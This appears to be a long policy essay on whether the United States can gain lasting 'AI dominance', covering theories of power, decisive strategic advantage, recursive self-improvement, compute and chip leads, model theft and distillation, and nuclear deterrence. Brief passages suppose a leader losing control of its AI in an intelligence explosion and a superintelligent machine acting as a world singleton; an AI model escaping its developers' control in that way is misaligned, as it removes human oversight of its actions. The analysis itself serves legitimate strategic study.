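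One actor can get another to do something without overcoming its resistance. Dahl used "power" and "influence" interchangeably, so a persuasive ambassador has power in his sense. The sociologist Max Weber had earlier defined power as the chance of people realising their will "even against the resistance of others", a definition the website Who Rules America sets beside Dahl's. Dominance requires the ability to prevail against resistance. A government that adopts American AI because it is the best on sale has been influenced but not dominated.

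David Baldwin applied this work to states, and asked that any claim about power specify or at least imply its scope and its domain, meaning the actors over whom A has power. His reason, given in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, is that political resources, unlike money, are hard to convert from one use to another. Nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack but are a hindrance in getting an American elected as UN Secretary-General. Baldwin compares this to an architect's materials, which we can't call sufficient or insufficient until we know whether they are for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

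An advocate of racing could reasonably reply that AI is the exception. AI that does all cognitive work would help with weapons, diplomacy, espionage and trade, so it might transfer between uses more easily than tanks do. Baldwin accepted that some resources transfer more easily than others, with money and information near the top. But he thought no political resource came close to money, so an advocate would have to show that AI does.

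In Dahl's and Baldwin's terms, "AI dominance" is the claim that the United States can, by doing *w*, get certain states to do *x*, which they would otherwise refuse to do, and that this raises the probability of *x* by a given amount. Trump's phrase, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", specifies only the base ("technological") and, if "global" means every state including China, the domain. It leaves out the means (*w*), the scope (*x*) and the amount.

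The blanks matter because they can be filled in to make very different claims. One is that Washington could get a small ally to copy its export rules if it threatened to cut off the ally's access to American models. Another is that Washington could get China to give up its claim to Taiwan if it threatened an AI-enabled attack. The first may well be true already. The benchmark scores and compute figures are nowhere near enough to establish the second.

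### Decisive strategic advantage, the singleton and command of the commons

The strongest term in the table, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The domain is everyone and the scope is everything, so the definition specifies what the White House's phrase leaves out. The level of advantage required is still relative to rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A state would therefore need an advantage over its rivals as they are when it acts, with whatever AI they have by then.

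Bostrom's related idea, the singleton, is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The examples in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that stays almost invisible in daily life, and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. All of them can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

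A decisive strategic advantage is something one party has, while a singleton is a way of organising the world, and either can exist without the other. For example, states could create a singleton by forming a world republic by treaty, without anyone having had a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, treats gaining the advantage and using it to form a singleton as separate questions. Grace adds that extreme AI capability need not bring a strategic advantage. Copies of one AI system might together outperform humanity and still be controlled by thousands of owners with different aims. A country might likewise lack a strategic advantage if its leading models belong to competing companies, unless its government can direct them.

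Posen's "command of the commons" is much narrower than world domination, though it is sometimes mistaken for it. The commons are the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. Posen held in 2003 that the United States commanded them, meaning that it got vastly more military use out of them than anyone else, that it could credibly threaten to deny them to others, and that any state that fought it for them would lose and be unable to try again for a very long time. Other countries could still sail and fly there in peacetime. The cost of competing helped to keep challengers away, since a modern nuclear submarine cost more than a billion dollars and only five countries could build one.

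This claim meets Baldwin's requirement because it specifies a domain, every other armed force, and a scope, the wartime use of certain places. But hardly anyone lives in those places, and on land Posen found "contested zones" where much weaker opponents could fight American forces with some hope of success. These zones included streets, mountains and low-altitude airspace, and his examples were Somalia in 1993 and Kosovo in 1999. He also left weapons of mass destruction out of the analysis for simplicity. Command of the commons is therefore an unusually complete kind of superiority and part of the basis for hegemony, but it can be lost. The Washington think tank CNAS later warned that American military primacy would not stop rising powers from acquiring the means to contest it at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

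### Four hard cases

Dario Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" makes the position of the United States that year especially relevant. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and the United States had primacy by any measure. It also had crushing military superiority over Iraq, yet when it demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait and massed an army to back the demand, Iraq stayed. Compellence, the use of threats to make another state change its behaviour, had failed, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out by force.

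In the following years Washington persuaded Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Stephen Walt (2002), in *American Primacy*, lists this among the results of American power, along with a deal to end North Korea's nuclear programme, though North Korea tested a bomb four years after he wrote. Walt thinks primacy is well worth having, but he says it does not let the United States act with impunity or guarantee that it gets everything it wants. Russia kept an arsenal that could destroy any American city. In 1991 the United States had primacy and a good deal of hegemony, but no state had dominance over the other nuclear powers. Keeping that position forever would fall far short of what Aschenbrenner's language of survival implies.

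**The United States and the Taliban.** In 2001 American forces removed the Taliban from government in Afghanistan within weeks. They then spent twenty years failing to make the movement accept the government that replaced it, and in August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul. In Dahl's terms, the scope of American power changed while its domain stayed the same, because the adversary was the same throughout. American power was close to its maximum over who held Kabul in 2001 and close to zero over whether the Taliban would give up.

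Baldwin, writing with Vietnam in mind, describes two ways to explain such failures. The strong state may have played good cards badly, or it may have held a great bridge hand in a game of poker, meaning that its resources did not suit the contest. The second explanation seems more convincing for Afghanistan, since several presidents tried different strategies over two decades with much the same result, though poor decisions surely contributed. Far better AI would have given the United States more capability, but it is much less obvious that it would have helped win the loyalty of Afghan villages, which the war was largely about.

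**A state with far better AI whose rival can still destroy its cities.** This state has a large lead and may have superiority. It does not have dominance over anything that the rival would risk a nuclear war to protect, such as its own government or territory. On smaller matters it might still get its way, because a threat to destroy cities over a tariff is hard to believe. So "does it dominate the rival?" has no single answer until someone gives the scope. (Whether AI could take the rival's nuclear deterrent away is a separate, factual question.)

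The case also shows that Bostrom's definition does not limit the losses a state might suffer in using its advantages. If the state could conquer the world by sacrificing thirty million of its own citizens, its advantages would be "sufficient" in one sense, but few governments would call that a winning position. To support a claim about what a race is worth, the definition needs a condition such as "with losses its holder would be willing to accept".

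Under Bostrom's definitions, a state that could dominate but never did would have a decisive strategic advantage, but there would be no singleton. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes this as an opportunity to become an unchallengeable global government, which Americans discussed seriously at the time but did not take.

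Dahl's account fits this case less well. For him, A's attempt has to come before B's response, and a state that never makes an attempt has only a base of power. It might still get its way if other governments guess what it wants and do it unasked, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether they acted out of fear or agreement. It would also be hard to tell whether the state was holding back or was unable to act. Readers of Grace's guide argued over this second question. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already lost a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. The United States never tried, so neither claim was tested. A government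 that claimed a decisive advantage from AI and did nothing with it would leave its rivals with the same uncertainty, and they might act on the more frightening assumption, that the advantage was real.

### Is dominance a coherent aim?

Critics of the race sometimes call dominance an incoherent goal. They may mean that it is undefined, that it is unattainable, or that states cannot all achieve it at once, and these objections differ considerably in strength.

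Critics are right that official statements leave dominance mostly undefined, but officials could define it. The extreme version is the easiest to define, because power over everyone, on everything, with certainty, involves no trade-offs. Lesser degrees of power are hard to compare. Dahl compared his ability to reliably make ten students turn up for a Friday exam with the New Haven police's ability to stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought nobody could say which power was greater, because no valid formula combines the scope of power, the number of people under it and the change in probabilities. In the same way, nobody can say in general whether a country that has gained influence over Brazil's data laws and lost some over Saudi oil policy has moved towards dominance. A government that wants something short of the extreme therefore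 has to say which states and which matters it cares about.

Even if nobody can attain world domination, it can still make sense as an aim, as ending all crime does. But while any reduction in crime is an improvement, a state that gets halfway to world domination may be worse off, because it may have frightened everyone else into an alliance against it. Even Mearsheimer, the best-known theorist of power maximisation, does not believe that any country can achieve global hegemony. He argues that distant great powers are too hard to subdue across oceans, and that nationalism makes a hostile country extremely difficult to occupy and rule. Those who expect AI to make world domination possible have to explain how it would overcome both obstacles.

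The remaining charge is logically true, because if A can force B to give way on some question, B cannot also force A to give way on it. Dominance is therefore a positional good, which one party can have only if others do not. Two states can still each force the other to give way on different questions, as when one controls the other's supply of chips and depends on it for minerals. But this does not make dominance an incoherent aim for one state, since every player in a chess tournament can sensibly try to win it, knowing that at most one of them will.

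Seeking dominance is poor advice to give to every state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. If neither of two states races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that AI development has these payoffs. Even if it does, each state's choice is coherent, and only the combined result is foolish. A state that seeks dominance should still expect its rivals to reason the same way and count their resistance among the disadvantages.

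Mearsheimer's offensive realism is the most developed case that states should want as much power as they can get. It assumes that states exist in anarchy, that all of them have some capacity to attack, that none can be certain of the others' intentions, that survival is their first goal, and that they are reasonably good at pursuing it. A state that is friendly today may have different leaders in ten years. On this view, a state is safest when it is much stronger than every other state nearby, so "the ultimate aim is to be the hegemon". American officials have reasoned similarly. According to Walt, State Department planners wrote in 1947 that "to seek less than preponderant power would be to opt for defeat".

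AI weakens one of the assumptions behind this argument. Mearsheimer assumes capabilities are fairly easy to measure because they are mostly objects that people can see and count. AI capabilities are not easy to measure, so a state that tried to keep a safe margin in AI would often not know whether it had one. AI might also seem to strengthen the argument, because intentions are still hidden and the stakes may be higher.

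In practice, Mearsheimer argues, states seek hegemony in their own region and try to stop others from achieving it elsewhere. By his count, only the United States has succeeded in modern times, while Napoleonic France, Germany twice, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all failed. In The National Interest's *We Asked John Mearsheimer*, he calls the United States "remarkably secure" because of its geography, power and nuclear arsenal, and sees no need for it to "pursue global domination".

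Defensive realists accept that states live in anarchy and fear, but think a state can have enough power. In their view, where geography or technology favours the defender, a state can be safe without being supreme, and reaching for more makes it less safe because others combine against it. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book in The National Interest, notes that the great land powers that bid for hegemony are "0 for 4". Britain and the United States, protected by water, mostly took their armies home after the great wars instead of conquering the continents they had landed on. The reviewer does not think this settles the matter, because defensive realists expect too much cooperation and the sea powers also expanded wherever others were weak.

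For AI, the disagreement is about whether the country with the second-best AI could still be safe. If nuclear retaliation and decent defences would protect it, then some level of capability short of dominance is enough, and a government that wants security has no reason to seek dominance. If a rival's superintelligence could defeat any defence, a government would have to prevent the rival from ever being able to use it that way. That would still only be a reason to stop the rival from dominating, and both countries could succeed in stopping each other. A government would have reason to seek dominance itself only if it also assumed that one of them was bound to get it.

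## Whether an early lead would grow and last

A government that seeks dominance through AI relies on an argument that starts with building the technology first and ends with commanding other states. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for it in 2024, in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstructed the argument a year later in order to criticise it. In premises, it runs:

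1. Some country can build very powerful AI, such as AGI, soon.
2. The first country to build it pulls far ahead of the others.
3. Its lead lasts long enough to use.
4. It can convert the lead into military or economic power that the others cannot resist.
5. It stays in control of the AI throughout.

Therefore the first country to build very powerful AI can dominate the rest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum combine premises 2 to 5 into one assumption, that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage. They add that racers need to believe that their country's security depends on who wins, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. I keep the premises separate because each can fail by itself. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 33 per cent. That is far from the certainty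 of "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but a one-in-three chance that a rival could dominate the world would still alarm any defence ministry, so a doubtful premise is not enough to dismiss the argument.

The first premise has a good deal of expert support. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates. If these forecasts are right, the argument then depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts.

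Aschenbrenner compares a large lead in AI to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. He says the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and notes that it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old speed, a lead of two or three years in AI would become 20 or 30 years in weapons, but a six-month lead would become only five years, far less than the coalition had. His remark that "mere months" could be decisive applies only in a rapid intelligence explosion, where AI improves itself so fast that those months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

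### How self-improvement could widen a gap

Recursive self-improvement can turn a small lead into a large one even if the follower never slows down. In a simple example, two laboratories build the same series of models, with the second always six months behind. The leader's first new model takes six months. Each model then helps to build the next, which takes only 70 per cent as long as the one before. After six months the leader is one model ahead. After 18 months it has finished six models and the follower two, a lead of four. The delay is still six months, but the leader now makes much more progress in that time.

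An early lead shrinks if the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. If each model takes 20 per cent longer to develop than the last, the leader is never more than one model ahead, and the two laboratories are level for a growing share of the time.

No laboratory could follow the first pattern for ever, since it implies infinitely many models within 20 months. Something would slow it down, and the second premise depends on whether that happens before or after the gap has become enormous. Diminishing returns may be one cause. Arbel and Tokson point out that the scaling laws relating AI improvement to resources are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in resources produces roughly the same gain as the last. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the eventual limits. The need to run experiments also slows progress. Even an AI researcher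 that thinks a hundred times faster than a person has to wait for training runs to finish and share chips with everyone else's experiments.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a simple model of how these forces combine. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the speed of progress in algorithms depends equally on research labour *L* and the compute available for experiments *C*:

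speed ∝ √(*L* × *C*).

If compute stays fixed, four times the labour doubles the speed of algorithmic progress and nine times the labour triples it. Cotra uses this relationship to estimate how much extra labour an observed speed-up implies. Progress also comes from more training compute, so for AI to double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported that their own speed-up is about twelvefold.

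Cotra's model can support either side. It allows very large gains, and she notes that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up implies superintelligence within a year. But in the model, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress only ten times faster unless the laboratory also gets more chips. The model also assumes that labour and compute matter equally. If compute for experiments matters more, extra AI researchers will speed up progress less.

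### Evidence from inside the laboratories

The best evidence that the feedback loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

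The estimate of the speed-up is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Including unreleased models also makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace, but thinks that the internal models rule this out. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check that finding, which bears most directly on whether the loop will continue, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

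Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. The laboratory may have changed in that month, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using the term more loosely than the company's October report did.

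There is a similar disagreement over how far AI can work alone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took extrapolations from METR's tests of the length of research task that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time, and compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times too long for Google's. METR found a similar weakness in its November update, which added more open-ended tasks. Models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the hardest part of research is choosing what to work on, faster coding will eventually stop helping much.

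Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought divides the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had thought. A doubling of speed without an obvious shortage of compute also rules out the most pessimistic views of the second link, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. He therefore now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow.

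Even a doubled pace would matter in a race. Suppose an American laboratory starts six months ahead and runs at twice its rival's speed for a year. It makes 24 months' worth of progress at the rival's pace while the rival makes 12, so its lead grows to 18 months. But this assumes that the rival gets no speed-up from AI, and Chinese developers have coding agents too.

### What a six-month lead amounts to

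METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, can be used to turn a lead in months into a ratio. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about a later update. The essay put the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow down in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year.

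If both competitors improve at the same rate, with a doubling time of *D* months, then a lead of *M* months means that the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

*R* = 2^(*M*/*D*).

For a six-month lead and a doubling time of 3.6 months, *R* is 2^1.67, or about 3.2. With the older doubling time of seven months, it is 2^0.86, or about 1.8. Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models could manage checkable tasks of up to 27 hours. With the 3.6-month doubling time, a rival six months behind would manage tasks of up to about eight and a half hours.

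The same lead in months is therefore worth more when everyone is moving faster. But exponential growth alone does not make the leader pull away. As long as both sides keep doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio between them stays at 3.2 and the follower stays six months behind. The ratio grows only if the leader doubles faster than the follower.

A ratio of 3.2 also does not mean that the leader's AI is 3.2 times as capable. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available measure can be used to rank models, but none can be used to determine how much better one is than another. The Epoch capabilities index shows steady, roughly linear progress, while time horizons grow exponentially, and Lewis thinks these are essentially the same trend on different scales. If horizon length were capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been a bigger advance than all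 AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The ratio of the two sides' time horizons is an even less direct measure of power. A factor of 3.2 could matter enormously if a 27-hour horizon let the leader's agents find a flaw in a military network that the rival's agents would miss, but it might not matter at all if the contest depended on how many missiles each side had. The ratio also leaves out how many copies of its AI each side can run, which depends on its chips.

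### The advantage in compute

In an October 2026 analysis for Forethought, Avi Parrack asked whether the United States could "pace the frontier", meaning run AI research below its maximum speed for the sake of safety, without losing its advantage over China. He concluded that it could, because that advantage comes from having about nine times as much compute as China, not from a few months' lead in research.

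More compute speeds up research because a laboratory can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research does not divide neatly into parallel tasks, so Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship held for whole countries, and each put all its compute into one project, nine times the compute would give about three times the speed.

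The other use of compute is to run AI workers. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many as China, in companies or in the armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China. This assumes that the country as a whole matches China's research compute once. If three American laboratories each matched it separately, the figure would be 15.

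These estimates rest on several assumptions. The figure of 1.9 applies to laboratories whose models are equally capable. AI has to be good enough at research for extra chips to substitute for extra scientists. Export controls must keep working, and American laboratories must stop China from taking their discoveries, which Parrack says they are not on track to do.

One of the three objections he considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States cannot. If the Chinese laboratory in the 3.5-to-one comparison had less than about 29 per cent of China's compute, a project that pooled all of China's compute would have more than the leading American laboratory. Such a project would be slow to organise, and the United States government could respond by pooling too, but American companies would have to stop competing with each other.

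The two remaining objections are that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly, and that the United States might misjudge its pace and let China pull ahead. In the second case, the models would no longer be equally capable, and if self-improvement is strong, China's better AI researchers could make up for their smaller numbers. Both objections are more serious if the feedback loop is fast, because Washington would have less time to notice its mistake.

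Others also expect compute to widen the gap. CNAS (2025) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which the country with more compute can train better systems, deploy them more widely and run the experiments that make the next ones more efficient. Yet China's best models stayed fairly close to America's for much of 2025 and 2026 despite the difference in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) helps explain why. Even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with less compute can concentrate it on a few good models and still not have enough to offer AI to the whole economy. So a compute advantage may lead to more AI in use well before it leads to higher test scores.

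### One level ahead, or fifteen

A lead may grow and still be too small to let the leader dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels (CL-1, CL-2 and so on). Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level *N*, AI gives a decisive advantage over everyone at level *N* − 1. But the advantage may come only from a wide gap, such as having CL-30 when competitors have CL-15. Very advanced AI would probably overwhelm a country that had only the AI of 2026, but it might not overwhelm one whose AI was almost as advanced.

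Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say how big a level is. If, for illustration, a level is one doubling of METR's time horizon, and each doubling takes 3.6 months, then a six-month lead is less than two levels and a 15-level lead is four and a half years. A country could plausibly gain a lead that large only if the follower stalled or the leader accelerated sharply, as in an intelligence explosion.

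The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe infer from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that states are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of the right weapons, such as drones, and robotics has been progressing too slowly for AI to produce them suddenly.

Aschenbrenner replies that the first superintelligences might be enough even before anyone deploys them widely, because superhuman hacking could shut down the armed forces of a country that had no superintelligence. Cyberspace is probably where a narrow lead could have the largest effects, since software needs no factories and a single unknown flaw can open many systems at once. But the target in his example has no superintelligence. A defender whose AI was six months behind could use it to find and repair many of the same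 flaws in its own networks first. The disagreement is about how much worse the defender's AI can be before the defences fail, and nobody has evidence about that for systems more capable than people.

An intelligence explosion would be the obvious way to gain 15 levels quickly. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

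### How a lead leaks

The third premise fails if a rival can acquire the leader's advances faster than the leader makes new ones. The easiest way is to read about them. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Developers also release whole models. DeepSeek built some of its R1 models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it, as Arbel and Tokson recount.

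A leader can help its competitors without publishing its methods, by showing that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more computation at this stage would help, but did not know whether the approach would work on a large scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but o1's performance showed that the approach worked, and competitors could pursue it knowing that. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may cause its competitors to speed up too. R1 is good evidence that others can follow a breakthrough quickly, but one case cannot establish how much of DeepSeek's speed came from OpenAI's example and how much from work it had already begun.

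Followers can also use distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that diminishing returns make advancing the frontier harder than catching up to it, and distillation makes catching up easier still. But a follower can only distil a model it can query. If the leader keeps its best system for internal research, as the American companies increasingly do, the follower has to learn from an older model.

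The usual question of how many months China is behind may mislead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled compute, espionage and the use of American models as tools. If much of China's progress is derived from the United States, China would slow down when the United States did, and might stay behind but never by much. Rivals can also buy some of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, since their programmers can use the released versions of American models too.

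Theft would do the most damage to a lead. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having paid to develop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the fifth of which would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach four or five with a few months of quick fixes. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) reports that Hacktron, a cybersecurity startup, broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts. Getting into employee accounts is easier than copying a frontier model's weights, but a national intelligence agency has far more people and patience than a startup.

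Aschenbrenner agrees with his critics on this point. He warned in 2024 that China could steal an automated AI researcher, use it to launch its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution than the Americans, and reach superintelligence first. He thinks the third premise is true only if the laboratories become much more secure, because otherwise the leading country's research also advances its rival's.

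A rival that steals the leader's weights is still at a disadvantage. If it has a ninth of the compute, it can run only about a ninth as many copies. It will also fall behind again if it cannot improve the stolen model. If the leader closes the breach and its models keep doubling every 3.6 months, the thief will be a factor of 3.2 behind within six months. To keep up, it needs either good researchers of its own or continuing access to the leader's models. A rival that could get neither might try to stop the leader instead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to consider sabotage and even attacks on data centres.

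### Technologies in which leads have lasted

Some technological leads have survived for decades. Arbel and Tokson, who think that knowledge generally leaks, name stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography as the best counterexamples. EUV machines use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on computer chips. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, only the Dutch company ASML has ever made them. Rivals know that such machines work, as DeepSeek knew that o1 worked, but this has not been enough for them to build their own. The advantage lies in factories, enormous investment and practical skills that engineers learn on the job and find hard to write down.

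Arbel and Tokson think that AI is different, because its advances spread through papers, online access to models and the hiring of researchers. This is right about algorithms and models, which rivals can copy in months. But frontier AI also runs on chips that depend on EUV lithography, which rivals have failed to copy for years. How long the American lead lasts depends on which of the two matters more. Arbel and Tokson point out that o1 shifted the contest from compute towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could compete. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the contest may shift back towards compute, since the number of AI researchers a country can run will depend on its chips.

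The chip lead has looked more secure lately. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China's older manufacturing process was good enough for AI and that China could win by building more power stations and data centres. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution once held a similar view but has changed his mind. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), he reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States, but that the gap in compute is still widening. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Anthropic is less confident that the advantage will last. In one of its two published scenarios for 2028, Washington fails to tighten its export controls and Chinese companies catch up with the frontier. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter controls, though the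 mechanism it describes is plausible. AI might also weaken the chip lead if it became good enough at engineering to help China build its own EUV machines.

How long a lead has to last depends on what the leader plans to do with it. If superhuman hacking were enough, a lead of a few months might do, as long as nobody stole the model in that time. Aschenbrenner also imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Those would probably take years to build, even with robot factories, and a lead in chips is much more likely to last that long than a lead in models.

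## Whether an AI lead could overcome a nuclear-armed rival

If the United States gained the AI lead that advocates of racing hope for, one that grew, lasted for years and was used to build new weapons, few armed forces could resist it. But China and Russia could still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. A winner that could command everyone except the rival it had been racing would have gained little of what the advocates promise. The fourth premise, that a leader can convert its lead into power that others cannot resist, therefore depends largely on how far AI can counter a rival's nuclear weapons.

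James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that an AI lead could do little to overcome a nuclear-armed rival. His essay, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume produced by Perry World House and RAND. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to devastate its population, so a small country without strong allies was nearly helpless against a great power. A nuclear-armed state can devastate the population without defeating the army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and 2 per cent of China's, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not made it give them up. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South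 Korea already have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea. That advantage has not made it obey, and it is hard to see why a ten-thousandfold one would.

Fearon compares conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

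A leader in AI could overcome a nuclear-armed rival in two ways. It could take away the rival's second-strike capability by destroying its weapons, cutting them off from their commanders or shooting them down in flight. Or it could make the rival's nuclear threats hard to believe even when the rival's territory or government was at stake. Such threats are already hard to believe in smaller disputes, such as one over tariffs.

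### The arithmetic of a disarming attack

Suppose that the rival has *n* warheads and that an attack destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

P(none survives) = *p*^*n*.

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of a rival's 100 warheads, its chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. More likely than not, at least one warhead that could destroy a city would survive. With 300 warheads, the chance of destroying them all falls to about 5 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each.

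Many real warheads share a submarine or a bunker, so their chances of survival are not independent. If the 100 warheads were split evenly among ten submarines, and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of sinking them all, but missing one submarine would leave ten warheads.

Missile defence also improves the attacker's odds. If it stopped nine in ten of any warheads that survived, each of the original 100 would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none would get through is about 90 per cent, again assuming independence. Advocates of the view that AI could defeat deterrence are right that no single part of the attack has to be perfect, but a president who ordered it would still be accepting about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city.

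Nobody would know *p* either, because, as Fearon points out, the attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps and could never be rehearsed against the real target. A president who saw a one-in-ten chance that the enemy had fooled the whole tracking system could not put the odds of success above about 90 per cent, however high the engineers' figure for each warhead. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, asks whether a president would simply trust an AI system's report of where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

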